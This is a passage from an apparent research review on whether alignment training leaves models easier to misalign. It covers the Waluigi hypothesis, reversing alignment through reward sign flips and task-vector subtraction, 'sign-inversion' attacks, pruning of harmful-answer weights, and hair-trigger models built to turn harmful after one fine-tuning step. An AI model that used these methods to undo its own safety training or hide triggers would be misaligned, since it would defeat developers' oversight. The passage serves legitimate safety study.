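The first premise has some support from emergent misalignment, where features linked to particular kinds of character affect how a model behaves. The second is plausible for web text. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its users have probably discussed them. But a chat model also trains on many conversations in which an assistant follows its rules throughout, and these should weaken the association between having a rule and breaking it.

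The third premise borrows an idea from information theory. Let K(bad) be the length of the shortest description of the bad character, and K(bad | good) the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the good one. The claim is that

K(bad | good) ≪ K(bad)

This may be true, but a base model's training text is already full of villains. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to Nardo's post, argues that training for a desirable property won't make its opposite easier to elicit if both are simple and already present in the data. For example, web text contains plenty of both politeness and rudeness, so a model can produce a rude character without deriving it from a polite one.

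Nardo suggested, based on the fourth premise, that long conversations would tend to collapse into the bad character, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the good character always behaves well, the bad one behaves well half the time, and both are equally likely at the start. After one good reply, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the good character, and after ten good replies they are 1,024 to 1. As the conversation gets longer, the chance that it has included a bad reply approaches 50%, not 100%.

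The conclusion changes if the model can only take recent replies into account. With a memory of ten replies, the odds could never exceed 1,024 to 1. Even after many good replies, each new one would have about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being bad, so a bad reply would eventually come. Nardo has since accepted that collapse isn't inevitable, partly because a conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as endless repetition.

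The fifth premise is strongest for a bad character who never misbehaves during training, because training would favor a consistently good character over one who misbehaves even occasionally. Nardo's main evidence from real models was a set of early conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not become polite again. People share such conversations because they are striking, so these examples provide little evidence of how often this happens, and they don't show that a model without the training would have behaved better.

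### A theorem about opposed components

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. They treat a model's output probabilities as a combination of several components, which we can think of as characters:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · P₃(o)^β₃ · …

Here, o is a possible output and Pᵢ(o) is its probability under component i. The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

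Each component has a profile vᵢ(o), which is positive for outputs it favours and negative for outputs it disfavours. To calculate it, take the component's log-probability for each output and subtract the average under P. We can then compare two components by multiplying their profiles:

⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σ P(o) vᵢ(o) vⱼ(o)

The components are opposed if the result is negative and allied if it is positive. The size of a profile, ‖vᵢ‖, is the square root of ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩.

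Now suppose training raises Luigi's weight by δ, but the model's log-probabilities may change by no more than ε overall. Luigi's increase alone would change them by about δ‖v_L‖, where v_L is Luigi's profile. If that is more than ε, changes to other components must cancel part of it. For small changes, the theorem says that

increase in opposed components ≥ δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖ − decrease in allied components

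Each increase or decrease is weighted by how strongly the component is opposed to or allied with Luigi. Lee, Kondor and Ngo give two reasons for the limit ε. It is meant to keep the combination stable, so that every component remains better off inside it than alone. It also reflects the fact that fine-tuning often penalises a model for moving too far from where it started.

The theorem doesn't always require Waluigi to grow, because weakening Luigi's allies can also cancel the change. The paper concludes that Waluigi must grow if it is the only opposed component and no other component loses weight. That case can't occur as stated, because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi gains and no other component loses, Waluigi must lose. The conclusion does hold if Luigi's added weight comes from a neutral component, neither allied nor opposed.

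An invented example shows what this means for overshoot. A model can give a kind, bland or cruel reply. The Luigi component gives these replies probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the Waluigi component gives them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a neutral component gives each 1/3. With weights of 0.2 for Luigi, 0.2 for Waluigi and 0.6 for the neutral component, the model gives each reply about a third of the time. The table shows three ways of raising Luigi's weight to 0.3. The last column shows the result after a perturbation removes Luigi and moves its weight to the neutral component.

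| Version | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Cruel replies | Cruel replies without Luigi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 33.3% | 38.0% |
| Overall behaviour held fixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33.3% | 40.5% |
| Weight taken from the neutral component | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Weight taken from Waluigi | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 28.8% | 35.7% |

In the second row, Waluigi has to grow as much as Luigi to keep the model's behaviour the same, so training leaves the share of cruel replies unchanged at 33.3%. Removing Luigi then produces matched overshoot, because the trained model gives cruel replies 40.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the untrained model after the same perturbation. In the other two rows, where training reduced cruel replies, there is no matched overshoot.

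Alignment training is supposed to change behaviour, and the more it does, the less the theorem requires any opposed component to grow. The theorem is most relevant to training that greatly strengthens a good character but changes the model's answers very little. Nobody has measured whether real alignment training does this. Lee, Kondor and Ngo caution that their result concerns components in a probability model, which needn't correspond to recognisable characters or circuits inside a trained network.

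They also prove that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same amount of overall change. This theorem covers only small changes. Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o are loosely consistent with it, since subtracting the toxic persona feature made misaligned models behave better, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with strengthening a good persona.

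### Are never-aligned models less affected?

Both ideas predict that the same perturbation should do less damage to a never-aligned model, but testing them calls for different comparisons. The argument from recognition is about learning to avoid harm, so the natural comparison is a helpful-only model, which has learned to be an assistant but not to refuse. The Waluigi hypothesis is about learning to play a good character. A helpful-only model may have learned much of that character too, so a base model is the better comparison.

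The results on emergent misalignment mostly go against the prediction in both comparisons. After the same bad training, helpful-only and base models usually became about as misaligned as safety-trained ones, or more so. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the main possible exception.

The white bear experiments allow only a rough comparison between base and post-trained models, but it points the same way. In Mann and colleagues' analysis, two base models, GPT-NeoX-20B and Bloom-560M, had the strongest rebound. Rebound was lower than Bloom's in two post-trained models, by 4.8 bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 10.7 bits in GPT-OSS-20B. However, it was also 4.8 bits lower in Pythia-410M, a base model, and the models differ in size, design and training data. Base models also have little training in following instructions, so their rebound may just be a tendency to repeat a word they have recently seen.

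These comparisons don't rule out a weaker version of either idea. Alignment training could make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out while also protecting the model in other ways. The two effects might roughly cancel, and final harm rates can't separate them. A better test would push the activations of a base model, a helpful-only model and a safety-trained model from the same family along a direction linked to malicious characters. If alignment training makes the opposite character easier to bring out, the safety-trained model should need the smallest push to start misbehaving.

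## What happens when the change made by alignment training is reversed?

Removing everything that alignment training added returns a model to its base model's behaviour, but reversing the change goes further. If alignment training moves a model some distance away from harm, reversal moves the base model the same distance toward harm, so the result should be more harmful than a model that never had the training. Erased Stable Diffusion does something similar with churches, because its target lies beyond the neutral prediction.

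### Why reversal predicts overshoot

Reinforcement learning from human ratings usually balances two aims: the model should earn a high reward, and it should not drift far from where it started. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, combine the two by giving each response y to a prompt x the score

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

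Here r is the reward, ρ(y | x) is the probability the base model gives the response, and π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives it. β sets how heavily drift is penalized.

Training looks for the π with the highest average score. At the optimum, every response must have the same score. Otherwise the model could do better by moving a little probability from a low-scoring response to a high-scoring one. Setting the score equal to a constant and solving for π gives

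π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal aligned model is therefore the base model with its responses reweighted by their reward. Flipping the sign of the reward gives

π_reversed(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β) / Z′

which boosts the responses that alignment training would have suppressed.

Suppose there are two possible responses, one harmful and one safe, and the base model gives the harmful one 20% of the time. The odds of harm are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If alignment training cuts the harm rate to 2%, the odds fall to about 0.0204, so training has divided them by 12.25. Reversing that change multiplies the base model's odds by 12.25 instead, which gives odds of 3.06, or a harm rate of 75%. If alignment training cuts the rate to 0.5%, the factor is 49.75 and the reversed model gives the harmful response 93% of the time.

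The table shows the steps in between, with the reward multiplied by a strength s.

| Strength s | Harm rate if alignment reaches 2% | Harm rate if alignment reaches 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 3% |
| 0 (alignment removed) | 20% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 47% | 64% |
| −1 (alignment reversed) | 75% | 93% |

Complete removal leads to 20% however strong the alignment was. Below zero, the better-aligned model becomes the more harmful one.

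The example assumes that there are only two outcomes, that optimisation is exact, and that reversal is exact. None of these assumptions holds for real models. A language model can give countless responses, and the lowest-scoring ones may be gibberish rather than useful help with a crime. Real training also stops short of the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model on a reward they could calculate exactly, it was still significantly short of the optimum after two million sample continuations, although more training largely closed the gap. Exact reversal requires the same reward or an exact record of what training changed.

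Even under these assumptions, reversal need not produce matched overshoot. Raising the aligned model's rate of harm from 2% to 75% multiplies its odds of harm by about 150. Multiplying the base model's odds by the same factor raises its rate from 20% to 97%, so the aligned model is still safer. But this perturbation would not exist without alignment training, because it reverses the change that training made. Alignment training could therefore contribute to the harm by providing a direction to push in, without making the model more fragile.

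### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone, using human raters' choices among sample continuations. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

According to the researchers, reversing the reward alone would normally have led to gibberish. But the error reversed the drift penalty as well, so the model kept writing natural-sounding text while it learned to produce whatever the raters liked least. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text heavily, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggest that any rater should have been able to halt the run, as workers can on a Toyota production line.

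This is a case of overshoot, since an ordinary GPT-2 doesn't respond to every innocent passage with explicit text. It also supports one part of the derivation, that a reward that identifies bad output well enough to discourage it can also be used to encourage it. But the training started from a language model that had not yet learned the raters' preferences, so the incident doesn't show that a finished aligned model is easy to reverse. The paper also gives no harm rates for the faulty run.

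### Arithmetic on weight changes

Researchers can also reverse what a model has learned by working directly with its weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights a *task vector*:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

They then build new models with the weights θ_original + λτ. A λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, a λ of −1 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47.

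In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model lowered its share to 0.8% and barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the share only to 1.8%, and a random change of the same size as the subtracted one had no effect on toxicity.

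They ran a similar test on three sizes of the image model CLIP, using eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. The last column of the table applies the two-outcome formula to the paper's figures as a rough guide.

| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Change subtracted | Predicted by exact reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, toxic outputs | 4.8% | 57% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy | 48.3% | 90.2% | 24.0% | 9% |
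| CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy | 55.2% | 92.5% | 21.3% | 11% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy | 64.8% | 94.0% | 19.0% | 18% |

Subtraction took every model past its starting point, though not as far as the formula predicts. One reason may be that Ilharco and colleagues chose the size of λ using separate test data, so they may not have subtracted the full change. Another may be that the formula describes training with a reward, while these models learned from examples. Still, the results, including a language model that became less toxic than it had ever been, are good evidence that reversal can overshoot and that it works on both good and bad behaviour.

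*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) later found that plain subtraction of the toxicity vector didn't reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B without harming other abilities. The paper attributes this to components that the toxicity vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. When these shared components were removed first, subtraction reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on control tasks.

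Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so the resulting weight change affects both behaviors. Subtracting that change once from the aligned model only restores the base model, which is reversion. Subtracting more should push the model away from both following instructions and safety. It might become more willing to cause harm but worse at giving a usable answer.

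### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) argue in a short opinion article, *The AI Alignment Paradox*, that better alignment may make models easier to misalign. Like the argument from recognition, their case starts from a model's need to tell good from bad. They add that alignment training separates this distinction from everything else the model represents. Someone could then reverse the model's behaviour along that one dimension without changing the rest, which they call a "sign-inversion" attack.

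They describe three forms that such an attack could take:

- *Changing the model.* A fixed shift in the activations can move answers from one side of a dispute to the other. In a better-aligned model, they argue, the two sides are further apart and the shift is more reliable.
- *Changing the input.* Manipulative prompts can draw a model into playing a bad character. West and Aydin cite theoretical work by Wolf and colleagues, which found that a long enough prompt can amplify any misbehaviour that still has some chance of occurring.
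- *Changing the output.* A second model could rewrite the first one's answers to express opposing values. A well-aligned model is good at telling the two sets of values apart, so it could help to produce training examples for its own "value editor".

The article illustrates these possibilities but reports no experiments. It also treats two claims as one, that a better-aligned model is easier to reverse and that it ends up worse once reversed. The two-outcome example supports only the second. In that example, reversing the model with a 2% harm rate multiplied its odds of harm by 150. The same multiplication would raise the other model's harm rate from 0.5% to only 43%, so reversing the better-aligned model takes a larger change. For the first claim to hold, better alignment would have to make each perturbation more effective, by enough to make up for that difference.

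Each form of the attack also has a problem as an explanation of overshoot. Wolf and colleagues' result applies to any misbehaviour that remains possible, and a never-aligned model has more of that to amplify. The value editor doesn't make the aligned model itself worse, because the harm comes from a second model trained for that purpose.

Changing the model comes closest to a true reversal, but it depends on isolating "good versus bad" from the rest of what the model has learned. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested in five Llama and Qwen models whether the main directions of the weight change made by alignment training were specific to safety. Changes along these directions had unusually strong effects, but the effects were not limited to safety. Maths training improved the model's maths more, and harmful training made it more harmful.

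A second test used models fine-tuned on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Filtering the alignment directions out of the resulting weight change made the models less harmful but also worse at maths. Filtering out random directions reduced harm at a similar rate, with less damage to maths ability. If these results are right, there is no separate safety direction to reverse, at least not one that this kind of analysis can find. This seriously weakens the case for the paradox but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker may accept some loss of ability.

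*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on the other side, reporting that reversing safety alignment roughly doubled the harmfulness of pre-trained models.

Aydin and West, with other researchers, have since proposed building values into a model throughout its training instead of adding them afterwards (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025, *From Model Training to Model Raising*). One possible advantage is that such a model would have no separate alignment change to reverse.

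### Removing a direction taken from another model

A perturbation intended to make a model safer can also backfire. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then tried to undo the resulting misalignment by removing a direction from its activations. They tested two directions, one from the medical-advice model itself and one from a copy of Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code.

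| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical-advice model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the model's own misalignment direction worked as intended. Removing the other model's more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

The medical-advice model may have been using the second direction for something that helped keep its answers in check. If so, the experiment removed a remaining restraint. This explanation is likelier than a sign flip, in which "misaligned" in one model means "aligned" in the other. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.04, so they were almost unrelated (opposite directions have a similarity of −1, and unrelated ones 0). Removing a direction also has the same effect whichever way it points, because it sets the projection to zero in either case.

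The result comes from a single model, and Li, Dai and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a random direction. They also didn't test a never-aligned Olmo, so 15.28% can't be called overshoot. The experiment does challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one misalignment direction. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those data have the same format, in which a user asks for advice. Changing only the format, by rewriting the training data as code or rewriting code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

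*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides another reason to doubt that misalignment is good behaviour with its sign reversed. The persona directions overlapped with the direction for ordinary assistant behaviour, with an average cosine of 0.565. When the researchers removed this overlap and blocked only the remainder during fine-tuning, misaligned answers still fell to 0%. The part of the persona that mattered was therefore separate from the assistant direction, not its opposite.

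### Do ordinary perturbations act as reversals?

Someone can reverse the alignment change deliberately, but ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and ablation aren't designed to do this, so they would reverse it only by accident. Removing the refusal direction reduces the component along it to zero but doesn't make that component negative. Even where the rebound force could carry a model past its base model's level, it doesn't retrace the alignment change.

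Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the most plausible way to reverse the change made by alignment training, since it trains a model to do what alignment training discouraged. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the weight changes made by harmful fine-tuning and by maths training with those of the alignment change with its sign reversed. If harmful fine-tuning worked by reversing alignment, its change should have overlapped most with the reversed alignment change. The greatest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths training. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, so the changes share some directions. But the measure ignores sign and gives an alignment change and its reverse the same score, so even a high overlap would not have shown that harmful fine-tuning reverses alignment.

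Giordani used a measure that does account for sign. For each layer, he averaged the models' activations on examples of insecure code, drew a line from the base model's average to the instruction-tuned model's, and located the model fine-tuned on insecure code along that line. A reversed model would lie beyond the base model, on the opposite side from the instruction-tuned one. The fine-tuned model stayed close to the instruction-tuned model in the early layers and drifted back toward the base model in the deeper layers. This looks like a partial removal of alignment.

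Giordani nevertheless suggests that misaligned data can reverse alignment. He compared the weight changes that training would make for the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching and when the user had not. The changes from the two sets of examples were often unrelated or opposed. However, he subtracted an average from the changes before comparing them, which can create opposition where there was none. Suppose the two sets change the weights by (5, 1) and (5, −1), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.92. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. If Giordani averaged over both sets together, the opposition shows only that the two sets' changes differ.

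Training on harmless data can also push a model away from refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned Qwen2.5 models on maths, code and general reasoning problems. The harm rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Both models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

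To look for a cause, Zhu and colleagues compared two directions inside each model, one separating correct from incorrect reasoning and the other separating refusal from compliance. In the middle and deep layers, the two were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Improving a model's reasoning should therefore also move it slightly away from refusal. This would be a weak kind of reversal, since most of the change is in other directions.

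The measured shifts fit this account in only one of the two models. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, the 7B model moved consistently away from refusal, by 7.08 units on average. The 3B model's shifts went both ways and averaged out to −0.013, yet its harm rate rose almost as much. Penalising movement along the refusal direction during training restored safety in both models, which is more persuasive evidence. However, the effect did not appear in the 14B Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Zhu and colleagues also did not measure how far the models had moved relative to their base models, so the shift may have stopped well short of reversing their alignment.

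*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory in which unrelated fine-tuning damages alignment without reversing it. The training starts almost at right angles to the weight directions on which alignment depends, then gradually curves into them. The loss of alignment grows with the square of the distance moved along those directions, so moving either way does damage, and the theory does not single out the exact reverse of the alignment change.

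*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also suggests that fine-tuning does not shift alignment in a single direction. It compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the original models. Average misalignment rose in many categories of harm, but the variation between fine-tuned models was often larger than the average rise. On copyright, both families became safer on average. If fine-tuning usually reversed alignment training as a whole, the shifts should have been far more uniform.

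## How can so small a change do so much damage?

Fine-tuning on about a hundred harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, even though fine-tuning rarely reverses the steps of alignment training. This suggests that safe behaviour depends on something small or fragile. If alignment training itself creates that weakness, this might also explain why an aligned model could end up worse than one that was never aligned.

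### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected several hundred such answers from versions of each model that had lost their refusals, then gave every weight W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

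The loss L is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.02 has a score of 0.5 × −0.02 = −0.01, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer slightly less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore make harmful answers more likely.

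Some of these weights also matter for ordinary tasks, so the researchers scored all the weights again on harmless instructions. They spared the weights that ranked near the top this second time and set the remaining top scorers on harmful instructions to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

In one test, the researchers removed the models' refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer for them to continue. Pruning cut the harmfulness of the continuations by 92% to 97% in three Llama and Qwen models, which often produced incoherent text instead. It lowered their accuracy on a trivia test by at most 10 percentage points. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Weights chosen using only one type of harm, such as malware, also contributed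 to others, such as hate speech, so different types of harm depend on some of the same weights.

As a side effect, the pruning raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions from 2% to 70%. It also left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples restored much of their ability to answer such requests, although the answers were often less useful.

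### Does alignment training concentrate harm?

Orgad and colleagues' central claim is that alignment training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, which are easier to separate from the rest. To test this, they pruned both pretrained and aligned models by varying amounts and compared how much harmfulness each lost for the same drop in trivia accuracy. They also tracked OLMo-3-7B through its training, using versions saved at each stage.

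The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved with a loss of at most 10 points of accuracy. In every test, the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer.

| Model | Refusals left in place | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 57.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 97.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 96.3% | 96.6% |
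| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3, early pretrained version | 47.1% | not tested |
| OLMo-3, last version before post-training | 77.6% | not tested |
| OLMo-3, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The first column mixes two effects, because pruning can both make a model refuse more and damage its ability to answer. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning raised OLMo-3's refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and removing its refusals eliminated most of the benefit. Mistral-7B, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed the same pattern. Pruning damaged OLMo-3's harmful answers themselves only from the preference-training stage onward. The pretrained Qwen model, an apparent exception,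 had probably seen some alignment data, since it already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers.

The jump between supervised fine-tuning and preference training is good evidence that post-training rearranges something deeper than refusal. It doesn't show that safety examples are responsible, since preference training also teaches other things. The second column has no pretrained models, so it can't show how separable harmful answers were before post-training. Model size matters too. Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability in the smallest Qwen model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, even after alignment. They say firm conclusions would require a study that controls the training itself.

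### Could the concentration cause overshoot?

If many kinds of harm depend on a few shared weights, slightly strengthening those weights could make a model more harmful in every category at once. A base model, with its ability to produce harmful answers spread across more weights, would need a larger change. Matched overshoot could happen this way, but the pruning experiments only weaken the weights. They show that harmful answers depend on these weights, but they don't test whether strengthening them would produce more harm.

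The models' harmfulness before pruning, scored from 0 to 1, allows a rough check. To get these scores, the models again continued the opening words of a harmful answer.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
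| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

For four of the five models, the post-trained version without refusals scored higher than the pretrained one. The pretrained models kept whatever refusals they had, so the comparison isn't matched and the higher scores don't establish overshoot. Specific, relevant answers also score higher, and post-trained models are better at giving them. This skill could account for much of the difference, since Mistral's gap of 0.11 is almost as large as Llama's 0.13 even though Mistral had no explicit safety training.

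OLMo-3 is the best test of concentration because its training stages can be compared. With refusals removed, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after preference training. Between those stages, the unpruned model's harmfulness without refusals rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, still below the early pretrained version's 0.70. Concentrating harmful generation does not seem to have made the model more harmful once its refusals were gone.

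The layout of the weights suggests reversion instead. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by pruning weights within five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model. They found no comparably small block of layers where pruning removed harmful answers. Damage to one part of a network could therefore disable refusal while leaving harmful generation mostly intact. This would explain how a small change can do so much damage without increasing the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

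### Emergent misalignment uses different weights

An earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* proposed that concentration explains emergent misalignment, because training on one kind of harm engages the shared weights and so brings out other kinds. The revised abstract drops this explanation, and the newer experiments count against it.

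Researchers fine-tuned models on three sets of narrow bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers before this fine-tuning reduced misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning weights chosen for emergent misalignment itself.

To find that second set, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on bad advice, collected its answers to new questions, and used those answers to score the original model's weights. They then pruned the original model before training it on the bad advice. Pruning substantially reduced misaligned answers on unrelated subjects in all three models. Pruning weights identified from one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another, so the three kinds of misalignment share some weights too.

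The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice about as well as unpruned ones, unlike the model whose persona directions were blocked in the earlier experiment. The pruning therefore limited how far the behaviour spread. It sometimes also made the models worse at other tasks, most clearly in Qwen2.5-14B, which became much worse at coding when the pruned weights were chosen using the sports advice.

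All three models had already been through alignment training, so the experiment can't show whether that training created the sparse set. Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on alignment training, though, since Wang and colleagues also found it in models without safety training.

### Identical answers, different futures

Unlike pruning experiments, which examine a model's internals, most safety tests check only its answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that such tests can't show how a model will behave after further training. Two models can give the same answer to every possible question, yet one can turn harmful after a single gradient step (one adjustment of the weights to reduce the loss on some training data).

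The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn:

f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

Consider two versions of a model that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. In the first, both weights are 1. In the second, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both versions return their input unchanged. We then train each for one step on an example where an input of 1 should give 2, using squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other.

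| Version | Output for 1, before | New w₁ | New w₂ | Output for 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Lopsided | 1 | 10.01 | 1.1 | 11.01 |

No test of the original outputs could have predicted the difference. In the full proof, w₁ and w₂ become large tables of weights, W₁ and W₂. Inserting a matrix A and its inverse between them leaves the function unchanged:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

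But the choice of A changes what the next training step does. Bakman and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that one step on given harmless data makes the model produce any chosen output for a chosen input. A second theorem extends this to many inputs at once. The number of bad outputs someone can hide in a model this way grows in proportion to the width of the layer between the two tables.

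The proof covers a simplified network that outputs a single number. It assumes squared loss and updates to only the last two layers. To test whether language models can behave similarly, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to answer safely before an update on ordinary instructions but harmfully after just one. The table gives the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

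| Model | Before | After a step on the data used to build it | After a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset | After a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, made fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, made fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The fragile models passed the test beforehand and then failed it almost completely. The triggering data had to be fairly similar to the data used to construct the models, but it didn't have to be identical. A step on maths problems had much less effect. Unlike the models in the theorem, a broad enough test could in principle catch these, because their original answers were only similar to a normal model's, not identical.

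These results prove that hair-trigger models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. In the two-weight example, training in very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a model that starts with balanced weights stays balanced and never reaches 10 and 0.1. Large networks are far more complicated, but for them too, a model that is possible may still be one that training is unlikely to produce. The original Llama barely changed after one step, and the original Mistral lost less than 7 points. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces such fragility, though they think milder forms may arise naturally.

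The theorem also gives no reason to expect aligned models to be especially fragile, because someone could hide the same behaviour in a network that never had alignment training. It does show that measuring A₀, the harm rate before a perturbation, can't guarantee anything about A₁, the rate afterwards.

### The curved path of training

Ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* works out how quickly their path could curve into the directions on which alignment depends. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the theory approximates the loss of alignment as

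loss of alignment ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much a change in each direction alters the model's aligned answers. This loss is a fall in the probability of those answers, not a harm rate. Most directions hardly matter, while a few matter a great deal.

After training for a time t, the change in the weights is approximately

Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is a straight line and the second bends it. The theory then needs three conditions:

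- Alignment depends strongly on only a few directions.
- The initial gradient is almost at right angles to them.
- The bend carries the weights into them.

If all three hold, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows as t². The loss depends on the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

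Loss that grows with t⁴ explains a sudden collapse better than an early one. If the gradient pointed directly into the sensitive directions, the loss would grow with t², which is much larger than t⁴ at the start. At t = 0.1, t² is 0.01 and t⁴ is 0.0001. On this account, harmless training should look safe at first and then do damage at an accelerating rate.

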